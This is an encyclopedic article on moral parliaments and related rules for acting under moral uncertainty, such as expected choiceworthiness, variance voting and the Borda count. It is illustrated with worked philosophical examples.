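# Moral parliaments: dividing votes and resources among ethical theories by credence

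## Moral uncertainty and the idea of a parliament of theories

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly that a person can consult when unsure which moral theory is correct, a problem philosophers call moral uncertainty. Each theory the person finds plausible has delegates in proportion to how probable it seems. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the idea in the 2000s. Others have since built rival models on it, including some that keep the bargaining but drop the voting and some that give each theory a share of the person's money to spend.

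Moral uncertainty, unlike uncertainty about whether it will rain, can remain when all the facts are known. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the nets would do and still be unsure whether she has to buy them, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. Such doubts are hard to avoid because equally informed and reflective people disagree about ethics, and people generally overrate their own reliability. In psychological research the book cites, subjects who professed 98% certainty were wrong about 30% of the time.

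Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem of moral uncertainty in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Philosophers otherwise gave it little serious attention until the end of the twentieth.

### Acting on moral doubt

In one sense, Alice ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, whether or not she knows what that is. Many writers think there is also a second sense, in which what she ought to do depends on her beliefs. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, compare this to packing waterproofs for a day that turns out dry. Packing them was a mistake given the weather, but it may have been the right decision given the forecast. The question is whether moral uncertainty works the same way.

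Two cases from MacAskill and colleagues suggest that moral uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. In the simpler one, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but is not sure. The risotto is better if animals matter and no worse if they do not, so ordering the foie gras seems wrong in some way, even if animals do not matter.

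The other case involves a sacrifice. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving all of it to the human yields 50 units of welfare, giving all of it to the chimpanzee yields 100, and splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, since she could have achieved 50 instead of 49 on the first and 100 instead of 98 on the second. But giving it all to either patient carries an even chance of a grave wrong, so splitting seems sensible. If so, the right choice under moral uncertainty can be one the person knows is second best.

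Some philosophers deny that moral doubt has any such bearing on action. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that if people ought to act on their moral credences, then someone who holds a false moral view is blameless for acting on it, which she thinks is plainly untrue. She imagines a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive but gives 10% credence to the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Harman holds that he should teach her anyway, and that the daughter could rightly resent a refusal. Brian Weatherson objects that a good person cares about other people's welfare or about keeping promises, and that caring about rightness as such makes a fetish of morality. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, calls the search for a theory of decision under normative uncertainty "doomed to failure". MacAskill and colleagues reply that one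 can judge how well people's choices fit their moral beliefs and, separately, whether those beliefs are true, and that caring about rightness is compatible with caring about what makes acts right. Every version of the moral parliament depends on some reply of this sort. The reply seems stronger in Susan's case, where both views are respectable, than in the father's.

### Three rules for deciding

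The usual formulation of the problem uses two quantities, credence and choiceworthiness. A credence is a degree of belief in a moral theory, written as a number between 0 and 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory provides for choosing an option. Some theories only rank options from best to worst. Others also specify how much better one option is than another, and for these theories choiceworthiness can be written as a number. As with temperatures in Celsius, the ratios between differences are meaningful, but the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions.

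My Favourite Theory (MFT) is the rule of following only the theory in which one has the highest credence. My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible, adding up the credences of all the theories that permit it. The third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), takes the strength of reasons into account as well. For each option one multiplies its score on every theory by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. In symbols, if p₁, …, pₙ are the credences and cᵢ(a) is the score of option a on theory i, the rule is to maximise

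p₁c₁(a) + p₂c₂(a) + … + pₙcₙ(a).

This is how standard decision theory handles uncertainty about facts, and the analogy is the main argument for the rule.

*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) gives a case in which the rules lead to different choices. A diner is deciding whether to eat meat. The meal would increase the diner's welfare by 10 units, and raising and killing the animal would reduce the animal's welfare by 100. The diner has 20% credence in a theory that counts animal welfare as much as human welfare, under which eating the meat scores 10 − 100 = −90. The other 80% is in a theory that counts only human welfare, under which eating it scores +10. Abstaining scores 0 under both.

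| Option | Animals count (credence 0.2) | Animals do not count (credence 0.8) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | −90 | +10 | −10 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected choiceworthiness of eating is 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × 10 = −18 + 8 = −10. Since that is below zero, a diner who follows MEC abstains. A diner who follows MFT eats, because the theory with 80% credence favours eating, and one who follows My Favourite Option also eats. MEC differs because it takes into account how wrong eating would be if animals count. With these scores, MEC favours abstaining whenever the credence that animals count is above 10%.

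### What goes wrong with them

My Favourite Theory (MFT), the view that people should act on the moral theory in which they have the most credence, is appealingly simple, but its results depend on how one counts theories. Suppose that Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under MFT, she should kill the one. She then learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly different theories, which agree about this case, and she gives each of them 30%. The theory that forbids the killing now has the most credence, so under MFT she should refrain, even though nothing relevant to her choice has changed.

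Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of MFT, propose treating two theories as one if the person is certain that they will never face a situation in which the theories prescribe different actions. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this makes matters worse, because hardly any two theories would pass the test. Someone might be 98% sure that benefits to the worse off count for more, but unsure exactly how much more, and so have 1% credence in each of 98 formulas that differ only in rare cases. If the other 2% is in utilitarianism, then utilitarianism is the favourite theory, and MFT requires following it even where all 98 formulas agree on a different choice.

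My Favourite Option avoids this trouble because splitting a theory in two does not change the total credence behind an option. Like MFT, however, it does not account for how much is at stake. A bare majority of credence decides the choice even if one theory treats it as trivial and the other as grave. Neither rule could lead Susan to split the drug, because no theory she takes seriously permits that.

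MEC handles Susan's case well. Splitting the vial has an expected score of 73.5, against 50 for giving it all to either patient. But the calculation requires an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that a difference in value on one theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another. The comparison is easy to overlook in Susan's case and the meat-eating case because the competing theories measure welfare in the same units and disagree only about whose welfare counts. Without that common measure, the relative scale of the theories' scores is arbitrary. If one divides every score on the animal-welfare theory by ten, the theory still ranks all options in the same order and with the same relative distances, so the new scores describe it as well as the old ones did. But eating meat now scores −9 on that theory, so its expected choiceworthiness becomes 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 10 = 6.2, and MEC favours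 eating meat.

It is hard to see what could fix the scale for theories of different kinds. Harman gives the example of pushing one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five. A utilitarian thinks it is wrong not to push, while a Kantian thinks it is wrong to push. The puzzle is whether letting five die is as bad on the utilitarian view as killing one is on the Kantian view. Some philosophers, including Edward Gracely, think such questions have no answer. MacAskill and colleagues think they often do, and that where they don't, one can still use a rule to make the theories comparable, such as rescaling their scores so that each theory's scores have the same spread.

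Even if the comparisons can be made, MEC is open to fanaticism, which means letting a very improbable theory determine the choice because the stakes according to it are enormous. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) gives the example of a theory on which killing any animal, even a tiny insect by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Almost nobody believes this, but under MEC even a tiny credence in it might govern nearly everything a person did. The same thing happens in the meat-eating case if the credence in the first theory drops from 20% to 0.1% and the value it assigns to eating meat drops from −90 to −90,000. The expected choiceworthiness of eating meat is then about −80, which is worse than before, although the diner is now 99.9% sure that the meal is fine.

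Not everyone regards this as a fault. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant want to avoid fanaticism, but in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) they acknowledge that philosophers have not settled whether it is mistaken or merely hard to accept. Fanaticism is also difficult to escape. A rule that ignores stakes looks reckless, as MFT does in the meat-eating case, but weighing stakes across theories requires a common scale, on which the theory with the largest numbers tends to win. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the tension between wanting to respond to relative stakes and wanting to avoid intertheoretic comparisons.

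One possible solution is to look at stakes within a theory, meaning how much a decision matters on that theory compared with the other decisions it covers. This needs no common scale, but it does need a way to give a theory more say over the decisions that matter most on it and less over the rest. People who disagree with one another already do this by voting and making deals. MEC treats the morally uncertain person as a gambler, whereas this approach treats the person as a group whose members disagree but have to act as one.

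### Bostrom's proposal

Newberry and Ord date the idea of a parliament to a suggestion by Bostrom in 2006. Bostrom (2009) made it public on 1 January 2009 in *Moral uncertainty*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that described what he and Ord had worked out so far. He began with two closely related theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, while average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than existing people, might raise the total by 5 units and lower the average by 2. Bostrom did not see how someone who gives some probability to each theory should combine the two numbers to decide what to do, and he expected the problem to get harder once theories of duty or virtue were included.

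His answer was a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues and then vote. The person does what the parliament decides.

Bostrom also added what he called an "extra trick". Under ordinary majority rule, a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every vote, so its delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore had the delegates act as if a lottery would settle each issue, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. A party with 49 delegates out of 100 then appears to control a 49% chance of the outcome, so the majority has a reason to bargain with it. The lottery never takes place. Without the delegates' knowledge, the parliament adopts the option with the most votes, and the person avoids the drawbacks of acting at random. Newberry and Ord later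 adopted the imagined lottery under the name proportional chances voting.

Bargaining is meant to let minority delegates give way on matters of little importance to them in return for getting their way on a few they care about a great deal. Bostrom gives the example of a person with 90% credence in moral egoism, the view that one ought to pursue one's own interest, and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly choose what suits the egoist delegates, with some concessions on the issues that matter most to the utilitarian ones. Bostrom suggested that the person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and otherwise live selfishly. He thought this approach protected against the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of always following one's current favourite theory.

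Bostrom presented the model as unfinished. He called it "a kind of metaphor", thought it not literally and exactly correct, and described it as "a bit under-determined". That description is, if anything, too mild, because the post does not explain how the delegates would bargain, what would happen if they failed to agree, or how many decisions they would face at once, and any of these can change the result. Bostrom mentioned that he and Ord were writing a paper on the problem, but it was only in 2021 that Newberry and Ord formally stated the parliament, which they treat as a family of possible solutions.

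### Votes or shares

The example of the generous egoist also leaves open what the utilitarian delegates' 10% entitles them to, and the two possible readings lead to different theories. The delegates may have won a vote or a deal over what to do with the whole income, or a tenth of the income may have been theirs from the start.

On the first reading, credence determines each theory's votes, or bargaining power, in a single decision that binds the whole person. Bostrom's parliament works this way, as does Newberry and Ord's. The model that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine has no voting, but it also fits this reading because it represents the theories as parties bargaining over one option for everybody. On the second reading, credence determines each theory's share of resources. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines agents for each theory who receive the person's resources in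 proportion to credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version a moral marketplace. Each theory's representative owns a share, may spend it on whatever that theory ranks highest, and trades with the others only when both sides gain.

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd, 2022) describes an investment banker who plans to give most of her lifetime earnings to charity and has 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money. If the theories own shares in proportion to her credence in them, 60% of the donations go to global health and the theories that make up the other 40% control the rest. If they vote on where to send the whole sum, and the delegates strike no deal, 60 votes are enough to send all of it to global health. A theory with a small credence is therefore safer owning a share than voting, but ownership gives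 it no say over how the other theories use their shares. Ownership is also of little use when there is nothing to divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a bystander who can stop a runaway trolley only by pushing a man into its path, an act that can't be divided in proportion to credence.

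## A parliament that bargains and then votes

In 2021 Newberry and Ord turned Bostrom's sketch into a procedure. In the simplest case, the parliament has 100 delegates, and each theory gets one delegate per percentage point of credence. Fractional percentages require more delegates. The delegates first negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion.

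As in Bostrom's version, the delegates expect a lottery weighted by votes (proportional chances voting) to decide the outcome. The person actually takes the option with the most votes, because a real lottery would sometimes pick one that nearly all the delegates had voted against. If the delegates make no deals, each option has the same chance in the imagined lottery as under Random Dictator, a rule that lets one randomly chosen voter decide alone. Newberry and Ord avoid that name because, after negotiation, the winning vote may well be for a compromise.

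Much remains open, including how many decisions the delegates should consider together. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense here and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are reasonably clear.

### Kira's dinner

In their main example, a woman called Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. The pie would be best for her welfare and the curry worst. She divides her credence among four theories. Under Human Welfare, only human welfare counts. Under Vertebrate Welfare, pigs count too but clams hardly matter, and under Animal Welfare, all animals count. No Pork is a theory of duty that forbids eating pork and doesn't address the other dishes. Each of the three welfare theories permits only the dish that produces the most welfare by its own measure.

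| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

Under MFT Kira orders the pie, because she gives Human Welfare more credence than any other theory. Under My Favourite Option she orders the linguine, which has the highest figure in the last column. The example doesn't include the scores needed to apply MEC, but Newberry and Ord think MEC would favour the curry, since the harm to animals and the breach of an absolute prohibition plausibly outweigh a small loss of pleasure.

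They expect the parliament to choose the curry as well. Sixty of the 100 delegates have strong reasons to bargain against the pie, the ten from Animal Welfare have strong reasons to bargain against the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry.

That verdict is hard to reach if dinner is the only thing on the agenda. The Human Welfare delegates consider curry the worst dish, so they would rather keep their 40% chance of pie than agree to it. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates slightly prefer linguine to curry, and the Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer them for switching. Even if all 20 No Pork delegates vote for curry, the count is 40 for pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry, and Kira eats the pie. The objection to curry is mild only by comparison with something else, and since the parliament makes no comparisons between theories, the comparison has to be with its other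 decisions. If there are other decisions to make, the Human Welfare delegates can give up the pie in return for votes on a matter more important to them. Newberry and Ord's rules allow such trades, and reaching their verdict seems to require one.

The older rules can also be described as parliaments with different procedures. Under MFT, the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is a form of approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable, and the last column of the table shows the count. MEC corresponds to range voting, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord have to forbid deals and tactical voting in the last two. Disputes about intertheoretic comparison become disputes about how delegates may score, for example whether they must report honestly on a common scale or must give their worst option 0 and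 their best 1. Variance voting is another such rule. Newberry and Ord's own version adds bargaining, though they admit that the idea of a parliament might seem to add little if every approach can be described as one.

### What the imagined lottery is for

The imagined lottery is meant to give even a large majority a reason to make concessions. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, proved that a real lottery can have this effect on real voters. In their method, each voter fills in a "consensus" ballot and a "fall-back" ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. They imagine ten people, of whom six favour the status quo, four favour a rival motion, and all regard an amended motion as almost as good as their favourite. If the fall-back were majority rule, the six would block the amendment and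 wait. With the random ballot, they face a 40% chance of the rival motion, so they have reason to accept the amendment. If an option is better for everyone than the lottery, and no alternative would be better still for everyone, agreement on that option is stable even against groups of voters who plan to defect together.

A lottery alone does not produce compromise, though. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, point out that under a plain random ballot nobody has a reason to vote for a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice, because switching to it only makes a voter's favourite less likely to win. They therefore let voters promise to support an option if enough others do too. Delegates in a moral parliament would likewise need binding deals. Newberry and Ord permit deals without saying what enforces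 them, and Kaczmarek and colleagues note that they do not specify a formal model of bargaining either.

Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament avoids the faults of its rivals. Unlike MFT, it does not depend on how one counts theories. Ninety utilitarian delegates have the same weight whether they represent one theory or ten varieties with nine delegates each, as long as the varieties agree about the choice at hand. The parliament also does not require comparing how wrong an act is on one theory with how wrong it is on another. Seats depend only on credence, so a theory with 0.1% credence has one delegate in a thousand, however high the stakes are on that theory.

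This protection against fanaticism has a drawback, which readers of the forum LessWrong identified in 2014 in response to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post inviting them to formalise Bostrom's idea together. In their example, a person has one decision left to make, perhaps on her deathbed. On the theory she finds slightly more probable, option A is a tiny bit better than option B, while on the other theory A is vastly worse. The delegates have nothing to trade, so the parliament chooses A. One participant suggested having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. Another suggested adding dummy bills that the delegates take to be real. Both proposals make one decision look like many, and the second adds another deception. Newberry and Ord claim only that their parliament is "somewhat sensitive" to stakes, but even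 that overstates its sensitivity in a single choice between two options.

### Can a parliament choose compromises that MEC cannot?

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament fits our intuitions about compromise better than MEC does. They imagine a choice between option A, which is excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on another, and option B, which is the reverse. They think a third option that was tolerable on both theories would be more appropriate than A or B, but that MEC can recommend such an option only in a narrow range of cases, and sometimes in none.

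If each theory's favourite option scores 1 on that theory and 0 on the other, then A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1). A compromise C scores (x, y). Under MEC, C's total is wx + (1 − w)y, where the weight w depends on the credence in the first theory and on how one compares the two scales.

Suppose first that x + y is less than 1. A lottery that gives A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x is as good as C on the first theory and better on the second. Its total under MEC is an average of the totals for A and B, so at least one of them does at least as well as C. C therefore cannot be the unique winner under any credences or intertheoretic comparison. Newberry and Ord correctly conclude that any parliament able to recommend such an option differs formally from every version of MEC.

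Their own preferred rule, however, would not recommend it if the delegates maximise expected score. Let p be the credence in the first theory. With no deal, the imagined lottery is worth p to the first theory's delegates and 1 − p to the second's. Both sides accept C only if x is at least p and y is at least 1 − p, and adding the two conditions gives

x + y ≥ 1.

So a compromise whose scores sum to less than 1 leaves at least one side worse off than the lottery. If C is (0.45, 0.45) and credence is evenly split, both sides refuse it, since the lottery is worth 0.5 to each. If p is 0.4, the first side would gain from C but the second would fall from 0.6 to 0.45. Moving only some of the votes to C would also leave at least one side worse off, because it would lower their combined expected score below 1.

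Compromises whose scores on the two theories sum to more than 1 do better. Susan's plan to split the drug between the human and the chimpanzee scores 0.98 and 0.96 on this scale, and her delegates would adopt it at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider an option worth 0.7 on each of two theories. Delegates would accept it outright whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. But MEC selects it over exactly the same range when it uses the same scale and w equals p.

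Outside that range, the two approaches can choose different options, because delegates may strike partial deals. Let p be 0.8, and suppose that 40 of the first theory's 80 delegates vote for the compromise along with all 20 of the second's. The first side now expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, up from 0.8, and the second expects 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, up from 0.2. The compromise wins with 60 votes, although MEC on this scale ranks A higher, at 0.8 against 0.7. MEC would also choose the compromise under a different intertheoretic comparison, so some version of MEC can match the parliament's result here. Whether delegates would strike this deal depends on a theory of bargaining, which Newberry and Ord do not supply.

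The claim does hold under some other parliamentary rules for compromises that sum to less than 1. Under approval voting, C gets all 100 votes if delegates honestly approve everything better than barely conscionable, though a majority voting tactically would approve only A. The Borda count awards points by rank, regardless of how far apart the options are, so a low-scoring compromise can win as easily as a high-scoring one. Most of the common rules let a tactical majority ignore compromises, but Heitzig and colleagues identify Borda as a partial exception, since a compromise may survive unless the majority reaches two-thirds. C could also win if the parliament had to agree unanimously on a definite option, with no lotteries allowed, and failure to agree would be bad for everyone.

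Another option is to keep proportional chances voting but make the delegates cautious, so that they might prefer a guaranteed 0.45 to an even chance of 1 or 0. Heitzig and Simmons prove their stability result without requiring voters to maximise expected utility, so it would cover a compromise that such delegates preferred to the lottery. But the compromise would then depend on the delegates' dislike of risk, which Newberry and Ord do not mention.

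### Split votes and deceived delegates

In a comment on Bostrom's 2009 post, Harras pointed out that the delegates' false belief in a lottery can cause trouble in Bostrom's version when several options are similar. Suppose eight theories, each with 11% credence, favour eight slightly different options, and on all eight theories a ninth option, X, is a disaster. One further theory, with 12% credence, favours X. The eight groups of delegates believe that X has a 12% chance whether or not they unite, so they see no point in agreeing on a single option. X then wins by 12 votes to 11, although the person is 88% sure that it is terrible. Kira's pie wins in the same way when her other delegates divide evenly between linguine and curry.

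Harras's example also limits Newberry and Ord's claim that the number of theories does not matter. The claim holds when the variants of a theory favour the same option, but if they differ even trivially over which option is best, dividing the theory into several can split its vote.

*Polymath-style attack* contains several replies. One allows only votes between two options, which stops similar options from splitting the vote but makes the result depend on the order of the votes if majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Approval voting would also deal with the example, since delegates from the eight theories could approve all eight similar options and give each of them 88 votes. But it fits awkwardly with the lottery, because a delegate who approves several options no longer has a single vote to convert into a chance of winning. The most elaborate proposal eliminates options round by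 round, with delegates who forget each round and believe every vote is the only one. This preserves the imagined lottery but requires deceiving the delegates repeatedly.

Newberry and Ord are untroubled by the deception. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice that the lottery never took place, but one can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not. They add that similar stipulations could avoid other problems, such as the incentive to misreport one's preferences. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the same device for choices that cannot be divided. They answer the charge that it is ad hoc by saying that a theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to give the person a concrete plan. In their trolley case, if the lottery were really held, a person with 10% credence that she ought to push the man would push him one time in ten. One of the three finds it plausible to randomise there,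 while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

This is a good reason for the person not to gamble with someone's life. It is a weaker defence of bargains that delegates strike because they are misinformed. In the 80–20 deal above, the majority's delegates thought they were raising their expected score from 0.8 to 0.82. They actually got 0.7, and would have got 1 by refusing to negotiate. The parliament also protects minorities only when there is something to trade. When no deal is available, a theory with 51 delegates gets its way, and the 49% chance that the minority seemed to have is actually zero.

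### The attempt to formalise it

The LessWrong participants tried to specify exactly what the delegates may do. *Polymath-style attack* reproduces a comment in which Bostrom said that he wanted to rule out blackmail among delegates but had not fully specified how, and that he had no rule for setting the agenda. One participant proposed a simple model with 100 members and ten bills, in which each member assigns a number to the passing of each bill and everyone knows everyone's numbers. Others soon found that the value of one bill can depend on another. For example, a member who opposes eating people but not cows would support a ban on eating people, but would oppose it if the parliament had just declared that cows are people. Voting in a fixed order also makes trades uneven, because one side has to cast its promised vote first.

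Participants in workshops raised a further worry about a hypothetical AI whose values were a parliament of this kind. If the AI built a more powerful successor, a majority of its delegates could vote to permanently exclude the minority's values from the successor. The participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this.

Many of the later comments replace voting with bargaining theory, using the credence-weighted lottery as the outcome if bargaining fails. One worked example compares bargaining with rescaling the theories' scores and adding them up. In it, a person is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D. On the first theory, A and C are the better options, and the choice between A and B matters twice as much as the choice between C and D. On the second theory, B and D are better, and the choice between C and D matters twice as much as the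 other. Her credence in the first theory is two-thirds.

Because the two theories are mirror images, any rule that rescales them by the structure of their scores has to treat them alike. After weighting by credence, C scores ⅔ × 1 and D scores ⅓ × 2, so they tie. The commenter instead applied the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the lottery. Under that agreement, the second theory's delegates give up B entirely, and their chance of getting D rises from one-third to three-quarters. If the credence in the first theory were slightly higher, rescaling would favour C, while the bargainers would still lean heavily towards D.

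## Variance voting

Under the rescaling rule in that last example, the person puts every theory's scores on a common scale and then applies MEC. No delegates strike deals or vote tactically, but the result depends heavily on how the person sets the scale.

Variance voting sets the scale by how widely a theory's scores are spread. For each theory, one subtracts the mean score over all the options and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean (the variance). If μᵢ is the mean and σᵢ the standard deviation of theory i's scores, the rule is to choose the option a that maximises

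p₁(c₁(a) − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + pₙ(cₙ(a) − μₙ)/σₙ.

Statisticians call the rescaled numbers z-scores. Subtracting the mean shifts all of a theory's scores equally, so it never affects which option wins, but dividing by σᵢ can. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so the total stays the same. One leaves out any theory that scores all options equally, since its standard deviation is zero.

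Variance voting is meant to give theories equal influence per unit of credence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate the need for this with average and total utilitarianism. If one sets the scales so that the two theories agree about worlds with a single inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice about population, because its stakes grow with the billions of people alive and those of average utilitarianism do not. If one instead makes them agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost everything. Either way, a theory the person thinks unlikely could determine most of their choices about population.

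The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. He argues that if a choice is trivial according to a theory, it should be represented as trivial. MacAskill and colleagues agree when there is a fact about how two theories compare. They propose variance voting for theories that have no common measure, so that neither can be said to have higher stakes in general. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave room for a person who knows the true comparison to rescale the theories anyway, to stop high-stakes theories from dominating.

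### Ranks and ranges

Variance voting does not work for theories that only rank options. On Kant's theory, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but the question of which gap is larger has no answer. For theories like this, they recommend the Borda count. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Its total score is the sum of its scores on all the theories, each weighted by the credence in that theory.

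Their example is a judge, Julia, who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A theory of duty | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

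Julia convicts under both MFT and My Favourite Option. She orders a retrial under the Borda count, where a retrial scores 0.68, acquitting −0.08, and convicting −0.60. A retrial seems right, since she is certain that it is at least second best.

Many voting theorists prefer methods based on head-to-head majorities, which also favour the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because increasing one's credence in a theory can lead to an outcome that the theory ranks lower, which cannot happen under the Borda count. In one of their cases, a military commander divides her credence among five theories and uses a method that picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the winner changes from that theory's second choice to its third.

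The Borda count is closely related to variance voting. If no theory ranks any options as tied, every theory assigns the same set of Borda scores (2, 0 and −2 in Julia's case), so all the theories have the same variance. But the Borda count does not use information about how far apart the options are, even when theories provide it. Suppose three options score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another, with equal credence in each. The second option is nearly the best on both theories and wins easily under variance voting, but all three options tie under the Borda count.

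Equalising the range of scores would also select it. Ted Lockhart, who wrote one of the first modern books on moral uncertainty, proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. This causes problems when theories distribute their scores differently between the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman who can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory on which every act is either permissible or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. If the ranges over all possible options are equal, lying is as bad on the second theory as moving from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. She should then let her family die, even if her credence in the second theory is one in 100 million, because that fraction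 of the utilitarian range still equals 200 lives.

Variance voting reduces this effect. If a theory puts half of all options at the top of its scale and half at the bottom, its range is two standard deviations. If a theory puts 98% of options in the middle and 1% at each end, its range is about 14 standard deviations. Equalising the variances therefore makes the second theory's range seven times that of the first.

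### Two arguments for variance

The case for variance in particular has to show that it measures how much say a theory has. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two arguments. One starts from the fact that a theory with the same score for every option has no influence on the choice. They propose measuring a theory's say by how far its scores are from being uniform in this way. With two options, one can plot a theory's scores as a point on a plane, where the uniform theories form a diagonal line. A theory that scores the options −4 and 1 lies 3.54 units from the line, and one that scores them 3 and 4 lies 0.71 units away. To give them an equal say, one shrinks the first theory's scores fivefold relative to the second's. For n options, the nearest uniform theory gives every option the mean score, and the distance to it is

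√[(c(a₁) − μ)² + … + (c(aₙ) − μ)²] = √n × σ.

Equal distances therefore mean equal variances. But this assumes that straight-line (Euclidean) distance is the right measure. Adding up the absolute differences instead of squaring them would support equalising the average distance from the median, while counting only the largest difference would support Lockhart's equal ranges. The paper concedes that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct", though it is mathematically attractive because it treats all directions alike.

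The other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when nothing is known about how others will vote. Suppose someone has no idea how her credence will be divided among theories, and then adds a tiny amount of credence in a theory T. This changes her choice between options A and B only if they were almost tied. The larger the difference between T's scores for A and B, the wider the range of near-ties the added credence can change, so the chance of changing her choice is proportional to that difference. If her choice does change, the gain as measured by T equals the difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and the average squared difference over all pairs of options is twice the variance of T's scores. So theories give the same expected gain per unit of credence only if their variances are equal.

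If only the chance of changing the decision counted, and not the size of the gain, the same reasoning would favour equalising the average absolute difference between options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think size should count, since under utilitarianism it matters far more to win a decision about a million deaths than one about a pinprick. Their proof also assumes a kind of ignorance. Before a theory gains the extra credence, no option can have a better prospect than any other, near-ties must be possible, and the chance that an option is available must not depend on which others are. Real people are not in this position. Someone with 90% credence in one theory may find that a little more credence in another changes none of their decisions, however the theories are scaled. The argument therefore shows that variance voting is fair from an imagined starting point, but not that it gives theories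 an equal say in the decisions a person actually makes.

The paper concludes that variance is the best statistical measure because it is the only one that both arguments support in some form. But a collaborator on the search writes in the online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed "in a certain sense", because it did not produce a clear winner.

### A hopeless option changes the result

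Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example to show a weakness in the rule. Abdullah runs a grant programme and divides his credence equally between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has applications for cash transfers to poor communities (a₁), leaflets promoting veganism (a₂), and locally eradicating a disease that mostly affects people but also harms some animals (a₃). A fourth applicant wants to study migraine by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals (a₄).

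| Option | All animals count | Only humans count | Total without a₄ | Total with a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁: cash transfers | 10 | 10 | −0.41 | 1.50 |
| a₂: vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| a₃: disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 0.59 | 1.47 |
| a₄: rat experiments | −50 | 0 | | −2.72 |

The totals are sums of z-scores. Since the credences are equal, omitting the common factor of a half does not affect the order.

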